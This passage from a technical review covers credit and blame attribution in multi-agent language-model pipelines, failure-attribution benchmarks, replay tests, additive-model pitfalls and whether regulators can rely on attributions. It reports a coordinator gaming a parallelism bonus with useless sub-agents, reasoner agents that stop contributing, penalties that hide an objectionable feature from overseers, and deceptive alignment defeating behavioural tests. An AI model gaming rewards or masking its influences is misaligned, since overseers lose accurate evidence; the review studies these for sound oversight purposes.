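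Researchers measured a message's influence by blocking the model's attention to it and recording how much the predictions for the next message changed. Before training, the planner and the reasoner both had substantial influence. During training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly, then fell towards zero, while the planner's grew. The reasoner often summarized or copied the planner's message, or wrote nothing. Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems went from 75.0% to 74.4%, a difference of three problems, so the reasoner's loss of influence is much clearer than any loss of accuracy.

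Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to the training loss, which divides each run's signal by its number of turns. If a two-turn run and a six-turn run both succeed, each turn of the short run gets three times the weight. This favours steps that end the conversation quickly, such as copying the plan.

The explanation is incomplete. The researchers say that short runs also have an advantage when they fail, because the loss penalizes them less. But by the same arithmetic, each turn of a short failed run gets three times the penalty. ReMA scores runs relative to others on the same question, so it rewards some and penalizes others, and the two effects should partly cancel. Removing the division reduced the laziness but didn't eliminate it.

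They therefore added credit for influence, averaged over similar messages in different runs. They also let the reasoner discard its earlier work and start again. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks for two model sizes.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two roles, no training | 50.24% | 55.41% |
| Two roles, ReMA | 51.97% | 57.24% |
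| One agent, trained alone | 55.08% | 58.05% |
| Two roles, all changes | 58.43% | 62.49% |

With the shared reward alone, two roles did worse than one agent. With the changes, they did better, and the influence credit seems to have helped. Removing it lowered the smaller model's accuracy on a set of olympiad problems from 52.34% to 45.31%, and also lowered its accuracy on the three other benchmarks in that comparison. Some of the gain may come from more stable training, since ReMA's reward collapsed to zero after about 150 steps and the new method's did not.

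The researchers describe the influence credit as "Shapley-inspired", but it measures a message's effect on the next message, not on the team's success, so a misleading message can have as much influence as a helpful one. The training signal also includes the final result, which discourages misleading messages on average, but a high influence score doesn't show that an agent contributed to a correct answer.

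Rewarding activity directly can encourage useless activity. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes systems in which a coordinating agent receives a bonus for running sub-agents in parallel. The coordinator can learn to collect the bonus by starting sub-agents that do no useful work.

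## Blame for failures in multi-agent pipelines

When a pipeline gives a wrong answer, its developer usually wants to know which agent to fix. Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. An agent's contribution here is its share of the blame, and most studies assign all the blame to a single step.

### Three agents and one wrong answer

Suppose a manager asks a pipeline for the company's 2024 sales in euros. The company keeps its sales tables in dollars.

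1. The planner writes a plan: add up the 2023 table and convert the total to euros.
2. The executor follows the plan exactly and reports 4.1 million euros.
3. The critic, whose instructions are to check the answer against the question, approves it.

The correct answer is 4.6 million.

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) studies pipelines with these three roles. Barrak traces a wrong final answer to the earliest stage whose mistake no later stage repaired, which makes the planner responsible. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the step at which failure became inevitable. When a later agent is explicitly assigned to catch a mistake, the run can still recover until that agent lets the mistake through, so under this rule the critic is responsible.

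Both rules apply to the same log, and no one disputes what any agent did. Their results differ because of the critic's job description. If the critic had been told to check only the spelling, the planner would also be at fault under the rule of Chen and colleagues.

Another common rule goes back to a 2025 benchmark called Who&When. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) formally defines it as selecting the earliest step whose correction alone would turn failure into success. In the sales example, all three steps meet that condition, so the rule selects the planner only because it came first. Taking the latest step instead would select the critic. The choice of agent therefore depends on a convention, even if we know the effect of every possible correction. Shapley values would assign each agent a third of the blame.

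Sometimes no single correction is enough. Suppose the pipeline has no critic, and the executor also forgets to convert dollars to euros. The results at 1.10 dollars to the euro are as follows.

| Errors in the run | Reported sales (millions) | Distance from the correct 4.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong year and no conversion | 4.51 | 0.09 |
| No conversion only | 5.06 | 0.46 |
| Wrong year only | 4.10 | 0.50 |
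| None | 4.60 | 0 |

The two errors nearly cancel, so correcting either one alone makes the answer worse. No step meets the condition in *Who Broke the System?*, so its rule does not identify a culprit. For such cases *DCFA* (2026) chooses the step whose correction reduces the failure most, but here neither correction reduces it. Shapley values based on whether the answer is exactly right would give each agent half the blame. *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) does not need a single culprit because it allows a failed run to have several agent-error pairs.

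### Benchmarks and current accuracy

Who&When was the first benchmark for automatically attributing failures to individual steps. Of its 184 failed runs, 126 come from automatically assembled teams and average 8.7 steps, while the other 58 come from a hand-built system and average 51.6 steps. Several people read each log and settled their differences by discussion, so every run has one official answer. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that their initial disagreement averaged about 20%.

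Researchers published four more benchmarks in 2026:

- TraceElephant, from Chen and colleagues, has 220 failed runs and records what each agent received as well as what it wrote. Before discussion, the annotators' agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- MP-Bench, from In, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, has 289 runs. Three experts separately marked every step they considered responsible, with no requirement to agree.
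- Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, collected 1,140 long runs, averaging 156 steps. People marked the responsible role and the earliest decisive error.
- *Who&When Pro* (2026) has 12,326 runs. Its creators replayed the start of a successful run exactly and then inserted an error, so they knew the answer without needing annotators.

The table shows the best results for judges, which are language models, or methods built on them, that read a log and name the agent or step at fault. The Who&When results and the LongRCA result for agents come from *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026). The LongRCA result for steps comes from Zhang and colleagues. The other results come from *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). MP-Bench is left out because it scores a ranking of steps rather than a single answer.

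| Benchmark | Best accuracy for the agent | Best accuracy for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 70% | 47% |
| TraceElephant | 71% | 38% |
| LongRCA Bench | 54% | 24% |
| Who&When Pro | 69% | 72% |

The two results in each row come from different methods or models. Early judges found the right step in less than 10% of Who&When runs. The judge with the best step result on Who&When found it in 55% of the short runs and 29% of the long ones, so progress has been fast, but long runs are still difficult. That judge had the correct answer to each task, which a developer may not have.

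Luo and colleagues improved accuracy by changing what the judge reads. Their method starts from the final answer and follows handoffs and repeated details back to earlier steps. The judge then receives those steps in detail and the rest of the run in outline.

On Who&When Pro, the model that most often identified the right step named the right agent only 65% of the time. It must sometimes have identified the right step but named an agent that did not take it.

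### Judge errors and disputed answers

A judge can miss the official answer because it reasons badly, because the log lacks information the judge needs, or because another answer is equally defensible.

Bad reasoning is easiest to see on Who&When Pro, where the location of the error is known. The best result there still misses more than a quarter of the faulty steps. Poor instructions can also lower accuracy. GPT-4o's step accuracy on the long Who&When runs rose from 6% to 24% when Ma and colleagues numbered the steps in the log and added a short reminder of the annotators' guidelines.

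Missing information also makes failures harder to attribute. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of Who&When runs, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from the agents' outputs alone. When they removed the agents' inputs and the system description from the logs in their own benchmark, their main judge's step accuracy fell from 30% to 17% and its agent accuracy fell from 66% to 54%.

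Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 Who&When runs and considered the official answer uncertain in 14 of them, for reasons that sometimes overlapped. In nine, the agents had restarted with new plans, and each attempt could contain its own decisive error. In five, the fault lay between two agents. For example, a coordinating agent told a web-browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the official step.

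GPT-5 matched the official step in 53% of the 15 certain cases and 7% of the 14 uncertain ones. The gap may be exaggerated, because the researchers noticed the uncertainty while comparing the models' answers with the official ones, which could have drawn their attention to runs where the two disagreed.

The experts who annotated MP-Bench also disagreed often. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, and just one marked 56.1%. The paper concludes that many failures have several reasonable attributions, and that judges did poorly on earlier benchmarks because those benchmarks accepted only one answer.

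These percentages combine disagreement about the main error with disagreement about how many lesser errors to list, so they don't show how often the experts disagreed about the main error. In the paper's illustration, one expert marks steps 1 and 3, another marks steps 1 and 2, and a third marks steps 1, 3 and 4. Half of the marked steps have a single vote, yet all three experts agree on step 1.

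The new scoring doesn't show that the judges are reliable either. In the long runs, the best model scored 0.44 out of 1 for ranking the steps as the experts did. That is far better than the 0.13 for a random ranking, but it still leaves room for many mistakes.

People can agree more closely when the question is less specific. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators classified failures on a software engineering benchmark using a taxonomy that separates an agent's failures from defects in the task. Their agreement was 0.929, where 1 is perfect, and the best automated judge reached 0.833.

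### How agents use information

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) examines what information an agent received and how the agent used it. In one example, a program correctly identifies Braintree and Honolulu as the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the final answer. Tracing the answer back to its sources leads to both the program and the agent, but comparing the agent's message with the program's output shows that the agent introduced the error.

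BLADE does this in stages. A model first estimates which earlier steps each step depends on. It then takes up to two likely sources for each step and classifies how the agent used each one. The agent may have used the source faithfully, passed on an existing error, repaired one, or introduced a new one, for instance by misreading the source or accepting an unverified claim. Finally, the model reads the whole log with these findings and picks the decisive step, which can be one that the earlier stages didn't flag.

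In the sales example, BLADE would probably classify the executor as passing on an existing error and the critic as accepting an unverified claim. Its final stage looks for the earliest decisive error, so it should identify the planner. The classifications would also help someone who prefers the rule of Chen and colleagues, because they describe what each agent did without yet assigning blame.

Guo and colleagues tested BLADE on 1,228 failed runs from five subsets of Who&When and Who&When Pro, without giving it the correct answers to the tasks. Its step accuracy averaged 57.6%, compared with 52.0% for the same model reading the log without the findings. Telling the model which steps depend on which did not consistently improve accuracy. Adding the findings about information use raised accuracy by another 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four subsets where they tested it. On Who&When as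 a whole, BLADE found 86 of the 184 steps, as many as Luo and colleagues' best judge, which had seen the correct answers.

The findings are much more informative for inserted errors than for natural ones. In the Who&When Pro runs of Magentic-One, a widely used multi-agent system, errors were inserted, and a decision that BLADE classified as introducing an error was the decisive one 59.5% of the time. On Who&When, where errors were natural, the figure was 11.9%. This may be because inserted errors are easier to notice.

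Guo and colleagues also found that a progress record in the Magentic-One logs revealed the inserted step in 636 of 811 runs, so they removed the record before testing. Any study that left it in could overstate accuracy.

### Changing one step and rerunning

A developer who suspects that a step caused a failure can check with a replay test, which keeps everything before that step, changes the step, and runs the pipeline again from there. *AgenTracer* uses replay tests and inserted errors to label failed runs, then trains a judge on them.

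Ma and colleagues automated replay tests for Magentic-One. A language model divides a failed run into separate attempts and proposes a faulty step in each. It then rewrites the plan or an instruction at that point, and the system runs three more times. The proposed fault counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents carried out the change in at least two runs but made little or no progress. The tasks came from AssistantBench and GAIA, two benchmarks for AI assistants.

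| Source of the tasks | Tests | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, AssistantBench part | 72 | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| Who&When, GAIA part | 99 | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 63 | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

A hypothesis about what caused a failure can be refuted very clearly. In one run, the model's hypothesis was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The agent had already opened the file, and telling it to open it again didn't help.

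Many tests were inconclusive because the agents couldn't carry out the change. In one case the browsing agent had to jump to the end of an article but could only scroll down one screen. The researchers later gave it a tool for this and improved its handling of PDF files, and three of the inconclusive runs could then succeed.

Randomness is another problem, because language-model agents may act differently each time they run. Suppose a pipeline that failed once would succeed in 30% of reruns without any change. If a change counts as a repair when at least two of three reruns succeed, a useless change would pass 22% of the time. A change that raises the success rate to 50% would pass only half the time. Rerunning from the same step without the change, and doing more than three runs, would help distinguish repairs from luck.

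Even a reliable repair doesn't prove that the changed step caused the failure. Ma and colleagues found that several different changes could each rescue the same run, as in the sales example. A change can also make a run succeed by giving an agent a better strategy than anyone could reasonably expect it to find, even though the agent made no error at that step.

Replay tests of single steps can also fail when a run contains two errors. If the run fails only when both errors occur, as when a planner makes a mistake and a critic misses it, correcting either one fixes the run. If each error is enough to cause failure, as with the wrong year and the missing conversion, the answer stays wrong until the developer changes both steps together. A run of 52 steps has 1,326 pairs, so testing each pair three times would take nearly 4,000 reruns.

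Rerunning has so far improved attribution only slightly. When Chen and colleagues let a judge check suspected mistakes this way, step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or six more of the 220 runs. One possible reason for the small gain is that their official answers depend partly on which agent was responsible for catching a mistake, which a rerun can't reveal. Luo and colleagues did not rerun any tasks and acknowledge they haven't shown whether their attributions lead to successful repairs.

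### Why more can be settled than in additive models

At the firm where experience always equals age minus 22, separating the effects of age and experience would require data on a kind of employee the firm has never had. The developer of a pipeline can often create the missing case. In the sales example, the developer would correct the planner, the executor and the critic in every combination. This takes eight versions of the run, each repeated enough times to average out the randomness.

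Developers can also read the messages between agents, whereas an additive model's training data contain only the total. Before running any experiment, they can see that the plan named the wrong year. Messages don't fully explain an agent's behaviour, since the same language model might write a different plan next time. But in a short pipeline, people who have the messages and the reruns can agree on which corrections work, so any remaining dispute is mostly about which rule to use for assigning blame.

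### Pipelines trained jointly

Most of the pipelines in these benchmarks connect general-purpose language models through prompts, without joint training, so the executor interprets the planner's message roughly as a person would. Joint training could change that, just as a selector and a predictor trained together can develop a private code. Replacing the suspected agent's message with one that looks correct to a person might then confuse the receiving agent. The replay would still fail, and the test would wrongly clear the agent at fault. None of the studies above tests this possibility.

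There is some evidence about assigning blame during joint training. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows*, train agents that design and carry out workflows. Alongside the shared score, they give each role its own penalty:

penalty = −(the role's steps that caused a failure) / (all of the role's steps)

A role that is responsible for four steps, one of which caused a failure, gets a penalty of −0.25. With a small language model, training one role raised average accuracy from 32.1% to 34.9%, and training several together raised it to 37.1%. These figures compare the number of roles trained, so they don't show whether the penalties went to the roles that caused the failures.

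Laziness in jointly trained agents could also distort blame. If a reasoner has learned to copy the planner, the earliest unrepaired error will usually be the planner's, even though the reasoner has stopped doing the work that might have corrected it. Researchers could test whether joint training makes attribution harder by inserting known errors into the same pipeline before and after joint training and comparing how often a judge finds them.

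## Whether oversight can rely on component attributions

A regulator might approve an AI system because its developer has shown which components drive its decisions. For that evidence to justify the approval, six things have to be true:

1. The attribution is true of the system in use.
2. It is the only attribution that the evidence allows.
3. It stays the same when the developer retrains the system.
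4. It correctly predicts what happens when someone edits or removes a component.
5. It holds for inputs unlike those already examined.
6. It stays true when training rewards attributions that look good.

Most uses of an attribution need only some of these.

| Use | True of the system | Unique | Survives retraining | Predicts edits | Holds on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a past decision | Yes | No | No | No | No |
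| Giving a person a reason | Yes | No | If the person applies again later | No | If the reason serves as advice |
| Editing a model | Yes | No | If the developer retrains after the edit | Yes | Yes |
| Certifying a system | Yes | Yes | If the certificate covers later versions | Yes | Yes |
| Assigning liability | Yes | Yes, or a rule chosen in advance | No | Yes | No |

Certification requires the most from attributions because it makes a claim about future behaviour. The attributions must also be unique, since approval would otherwise depend on which analyst did the work. Liability concerns a past event, so later versions don't matter, but a court may ask whether the harm would have happened without the component. The table leaves out training pressure, which can undermine any of these uses once developers train systems to produce good attributions.

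### Editing the asthma term

The pneumonia model mentioned earlier is a good test of editing. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues used records of 14,199 patients to predict the risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. The model has 46 single-feature terms and ten interactions. Its asthma term lowers the predicted risk because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit could send these patients home.

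Caruana and colleagues write that a developer can repair the model by setting the asthma term to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Every term averages zero over the training data, so removing one leaves the average risk score unchanged. The developer could also delete asthma from the data and retrain, but that would change the curves of correlated features.

In an invented example, asthma lowers a risk score by 0.4 and wheezing has no effect of its own. Asthma affects 60% of the patients who wheeze and 5% of those who don't. A model retrained without the asthma feature will use wheezing as a substitute and lower every wheezing patient's score by 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.05), or 0.22.

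| Version | Wheezing patient with asthma | Wheezing patient without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.40 | 0 |
| Asthma term set to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Asthma deleted, model retrained | −0.22 | −0.22 |

Retraining roughly halves the error for wheezing patients with asthma but creates a new error for wheezing patients without asthma. It also moves the error to a term that doctors have less reason to question. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, therefore advises developers to keep suspect features during training, let the model become as biased as it can, and edit the terms afterwards.

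Editing has limits too. Setting the asthma term to zero removes only the part of the treatment effect that training put in that term. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients too received earlier or more aggressive care. The records can't show how far to raise the asthma term, because most of the asthmatic patients in them received intensive care.

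The heart-rate curve in the same model shows why a true attribution may not hold on new inputs. The recorded rate is 0 for 91% of patients, because nobody measured it or staff assumed it was normal. No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120, yet the curve still covers that range. If a hospital started entering normal heart rates, the predictions would depend on a part of the curve that isn't based on any data.

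Written terms can also give a court some help in settling liability. Suppose a hospital admits anyone with a predicted risk above 10%. It sends home a patient with asthma and a history of chest pain, whose log-odds of −2.3 give a risk of 9.1%, and the patient dies. If each condition's term subtracted 0.3 from the log-odds, removing either term would have raised the log-odds to −2.0 and the risk to 11.9%, so the hospital would have admitted the patient. A court can work out from the model what would have happened without each term, but it would still need a rule for assigning blame, as with failed pipelines.

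### Air pollution and daily deaths

In studies of air pollution, an attribution was itself evidence for regulation. Researchers compared daily deaths with daily levels of PM10, which are airborne particles less than 10 micrometres across. They often used a GAM of roughly this form:

log(expected deaths) = constant + β × PM10 + s₁(temperature) + s₂(date) + day-of-week effect

Here s₁ and s₂ are smooth curves, and β measures pollution's contribution, meaning the term written for it in the model. Pollution varies with the weather and the season, so these terms can partly replace one another.

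In *On the Use of Generalized Additive Models in Time-Series Studies*, Dominici, McDermott and colleagues (2002) re-analysed data from the 90 largest US cities. The table gives the increase in deaths for each additional 10 micrograms of PM10 per cubic metre of air.

| Method | Increase in deaths | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GAM, original software settings | 0.41% | 0.05 |
| GAM, strict settings | 0.27% | 0.05 |
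| Regression with fixed sets of spline curves | 0.21% | 0.06 |

Changing the convergence settings alone lowered the estimate from 0.41% to 0.27%. The statistics program S-Plus fitted the GAM by backfitting, with a default limit of ten cycles and a tolerance of 0.001. These defaults were too coarse for such a small effect, so the program stopped before the estimates had settled. The strict settings allowed 1,000 cycles and used a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵.

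Concurvity made this problem worse because it slows backfitting. In a linear model with two features whose correlation is ρ, each cycle multiplies the remaining error by ρ², so a cycle leaves 36% of the error at a correlation of 0.6 and 81% at 0.9. In simulations based on Pittsburgh, where the researchers knew the true effect, estimates were 36% too high under the default settings and 7% too high under the strict ones. The bias under the default settings grew as concurvity increased.

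Concurvity also caused a separate fault in the standard errors. *New Problems for an Old Design* (Samet, Dominici and colleagues, 2002) credits Ramsay, Burnett and Krewski with pointing it out. *Improved Semi-Parametric Time Series Models of Air Pollution and Mortality* (Dominici, McDermott and Hastie, 2004) explains that S-Plus treated the smooth curves as straight lines when it calculated the standard error of β, and so overestimated how much pollution varied independently of season and weather.

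For example, suppose smooth curves of temperature and date predict PM10 with a correlation of 0.6, but straight lines can't predict it at all. Then only 64% of the variance in PM10 is independent of the other terms, but the program treats all of it as independent. The reported standard error is therefore 80% (√0.64) of the correct value. Running more cycles doesn't fix this, so the 2004 paper gives an exact formula.

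The error for all 90 cities together was hardly affected. According to Samet and colleagues, the model underestimated the uncertainty within each city and overestimated the differences between cities by a matching amount. These two mistakes offset each other, much as components can compensate for each other, so the total uncertainty was about right.

These faults delayed the US Environmental Protection Agency's review of its limits on particles, because the agency identified nearly 40 published articles that used GAMs and asked their authors to re-analyse the data.

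The link between pollution and deaths persisted when Dominici and colleagues varied the flexibility of the season and weather curves from a third to three times the original level. Even with the most flexible curves, the estimate was 0.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.35%. The evidence for a harmful effect was therefore much stronger than the evidence for its exact size. In the 2002 regression with spline curves, making the seasonal curve less flexible raised the estimate from 0.21% to 0.31%.

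There is also no standard correction for concurvity. In *Exploring bias in a generalized additive model for spatial air pollution data*, Ramsay, Burnett and Krewski (2003) studied models that include a smooth function of location. They found that the size and direction of the bias depended on the kind of concurvity, so a regulator couldn't correct the published estimates by reducing them all by the same fraction.

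### Two reasons for one refusal

Suppose that, among a bank's past customers, total debt was almost always twice card debt. The bank could fit two equally accurate models, as Zhang and colleagues did when they replaced one feature with a near-substitute. The first adds 0.4 risk points for each thousand euros of card debt, and the second adds 0.2 points for each thousand of total debt. Both add one point if the applicant has held their job for less than a year. The bank refuses anyone with more than four points.

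An applicant with a new job owes 10,000 euros on cards and 20,000 in total.

| | Card-debt model | Total-debt model |
|---|---|---|
| Points from debt | 4 | 4 |
| Points from new job | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 5 (refused) | 5 (refused) |
| Main reason for refusal | Card debt | Total debt |
| Total after moving 5,000 from cards to a bank loan | 3 (accepted) | 5 (refused) |

Each reason is true of its own model, so the bank can give an honest reason by reporting the terms of the model it used. But that reason is less reliable as advice. If the bank uses the card-debt model and the applicant takes out a loan to pay off part of the card debt, the next application will succeed only if the bank hasn't switched to the total-debt model, and past accuracy gives the bank no reason to avoid switching.

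Article 86(1) of the EU's AI Act, as amended in 2026, entitles people affected by certain automated decisions to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision (quoted in Mahale, *Explanation Multiplicity*, 2026). This wording doesn't require the explanation to be the only possible one, so a truthful report of the deployed model's terms could probably satisfy it. A lender whose model has no written terms would find such a report harder to provide.

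### One network, thousands of analyses

The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to document the "general logic" of those systems. For a neural network, a provider might submit a circuit. Mahale tested whether different analysts would submit compatible circuits for the same network.

The study examined how GPT-2 small completes a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. It varied seven choices, including how to search for a circuit, what to replace an ablated component with, and how to score a circuit. Every option came from published software. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers were most important and how many components were involved.

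One search method crashed every time. The others left 15,840 combinations of settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit.

| Statement | Share of circuits |
|---|---|
| Early layers, many components | 41.1% |
| Late layers, few components | 28.5% |
| Late layers, a moderate number of components | 8.7% |
| Six other statements | 21.7% |

The two most common statements contradict each other. Two combinations of settings chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. Mahale proposes letting a provider file such evidence only if a large majority of defensible analyses agree. The most common statement reached only 41.1%, well below the most lenient threshold of 80%.

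Agreeing on one setting would not solve the problem. Using the same method to score circuits made the most difference, but the statements still differed in 59.4% of pairs. Using the same random sample of prompts made almost no difference.

We can't infer from the 73.2% how often two real analysts would disagree, because analysts don't choose settings at random. Also, 52% of the circuits came from one scoring method, since the size rule eliminated most of those found with the others. Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and considered only which layers were most important, the disagreement fell to 27.1%.

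Some of the circuits were also poor explanations. A third of them had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right on about 51% of the examples, which is close to chance. An overseer could reject these for failing at the task. All circuits with at least 5,000 connections led to the same statement, but so did random sets of connections of that size, so their agreement means little. The results for circuits with 1,000 or 2,000 connections are more worrying. The statements from discovered circuits of those sizes differed in more than half of pairs, although random sets of the same sizes always led to the same statement.

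The study covers one small model and one task, so the exact rates may not apply to others. But it shows that a circuit can depend heavily on the analyst's choices even when the network, the task and the software stay the same. A single circuit is therefore weak evidence for certification, unless the provider also shows that other reasonable analyses support the same claim.

### Rewarding good attributions

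Once overseers start to judge systems by their attributions, developers have a reason to train for better-looking ones. Suppose a regulator objects to a feature X₁, and a developer adds a penalty on its coefficient. The true relationship is Y = X₁ + noise, and a second feature X₂ has correlation ρ with X₁. Both features have variance 1. Training minimizes

mean squared error + λb₁²

where b₁ and b₂ are the two coefficients. The solution is

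b₁ = (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² + λ) and b₂ = ρ(1 − b₁)

For λ = 0.1, this gives the following results.

| Correlation ρ | b₁ | b₂ | Rise in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When the features are identical, even the smallest penalty reduces b₁ to zero without changing any prediction. The attribution is still true of the model, but an overseer would be wrong to conclude from it that the objectionable influence had gone. The models of the COMPAS data that showed almost no effect of race could mislead an overseer in the same way, although nobody had trained them to hide an effect.

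Penalizing the outcome avoids this particular trick. Medina-Olivares and colleagues penalize differences between groups' distributions of predicted default risk. In a simulation where one feature differed between the groups, a stronger penalty pushed that feature's coefficient towards zero and changed the others relatively little. The coefficient shrank because the predictions had changed. Moving the effect to a substitute feature without changing the predictions would not have reduced the penalty.

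Scores for explanations can also be manipulated. Mahale cites work by Hsia and colleagues showing that two common scores can rise without any change in the predictions or the explanations. Both are among the four scores in the GPT-2 study, and one of them is behind 52% of its circuits.

### Testing the whole system instead

Overseers could avoid these problems by testing only what the whole system does. A system's combined output is observable even when its components' contributions to it are not identifiable, and the same tests work for additive models, language models and agent pipelines. For example, an overseer can check whether a bank's model treats two groups differently by comparing its decisions for those groups, without knowing how any component works.

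But a test can share the flaws of the training data. The pneumonia model's mistaken asthma term made it more accurate in ordinary tests on held-out patients, because hospitals had given intensive care to the asthma patients in both the training and test data. Caruana makes this point about several of the model's terms.

An overseer could also have found this by testing the whole system, entering the same patient first without asthma and then with it, and seeing the predicted risk fall. This test works on any model, but someone first has to think of asthma or check every feature. Problems that involve a combination of features are harder to find this way, because there are many more combinations than features.

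Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. If 3,000 randomly chosen tests produce no failures, an overseer can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. This holds only for inputs drawn from the same source, and only if the system behaves the same way outside the test. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, argue that standard behavioural safety methods are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. They discuss combining behavioural tests with evidence about internal mechanisms, but list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk. A provider who submitted just one of the GPT-2 circuits could easily give an overseer such false confidence.

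### Useful without being unique

An attribution can lead to a discovery even if other attributions fit equally well. In the 1990s, researchers on the original pneumonia project found the asthma pattern in a simple rule-based model. They rejected a more accurate neural network because they feared it contained similar patterns that nobody could find. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the later additive model revealed two patterns the rule-based model had not shown: chest pain and heart disease also lowered the predicted risk. The researchers believe the neural network had learned these patterns too.

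None of this required the curves to be unique, because doctors needed only a reason to ask why a dangerous condition appeared to be protective. They could answer that question by looking at how hospitals treated these patients. If the curve had been misleading, they would have lost some time investigating it.

This defence supports using non-unique attributions to find problems, but not to certify that there are none. If one good model shows an effect of race, an auditor has a reason to investigate, even if another good model shows none, as happened with the COMPAS data.

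### What an overseer can ask for

Each of the six conditions has its own checks, and an overseer needs only those that matter for the intended use.

| Condition | Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| True of the system in use | Recompute a sample of real decisions from the reported terms | The terms don't add up to the system's output |
| Unique | Compare equally accurate models, or circuits from different defensible settings | An effect changes sign, or a behaviour moves from early to late layers |
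| Survives retraining | Retrain with new seeds, new samples of the data and one feature removed | Other curves change substantially |
| Predicts edits | Record predictions, then edit or remove components singly and in pairs | The effects differ from the predictions |
| Holds on new inputs | Show how much data lies behind each part of a curve, and test on later data | Decisions depend on regions with little or no data |
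| Survives training pressure | Disclose any use of attributions in training, and apply a method the developer did not train against | Attributions improve while predictions stay the same |

When a model combines a linear part with a neural network, an overseer can ask what share of the variation in the log-odds comes from the linear part. In simulations by Medina-Olivares and colleagues, this share was 98% to 100% when the true relationship was linear and about 44% to 56% when it also included curves and interactions. If the share is low, the overseer should ask for an explanation of the network as well as the coefficients.

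Concurvity is easy to measure before looking at any outcomes. Dominici and colleagues predicted PM10 in Pittsburgh from smooth functions of temperature and date, and the predictions correlated at 0.60 with the actual levels. An overseer can ask for the same correlation for any feature that matters to a decision, and treat a value near 1 as a warning. The overseer should also ask how the software calculates its standard errors, since faulty standard errors in S-Plus hid this problem.

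Retraining with a correlated feature removed is a harder test of the remaining curves than changing the seed. When testing an edit, it helps if the developer records specific predictions beforehand, as the researchers did for Command A+. Testing pairs of components is slower, but it can reveal a backup that removing one component at a time would miss.

For circuits, Mahale proposes that the provider list every defensible setting, publish the program that turns circuits into statements, and report what share of the analyses agree and how many produced no circuit. A provider could leave out settings that give inconvenient answers, so the overseer should write the list, or at least approve it, before the analysis begins. The overseer should also require each circuit to perform the task well, because analyses can agree on a circuit that doesn't explain the behaviour.
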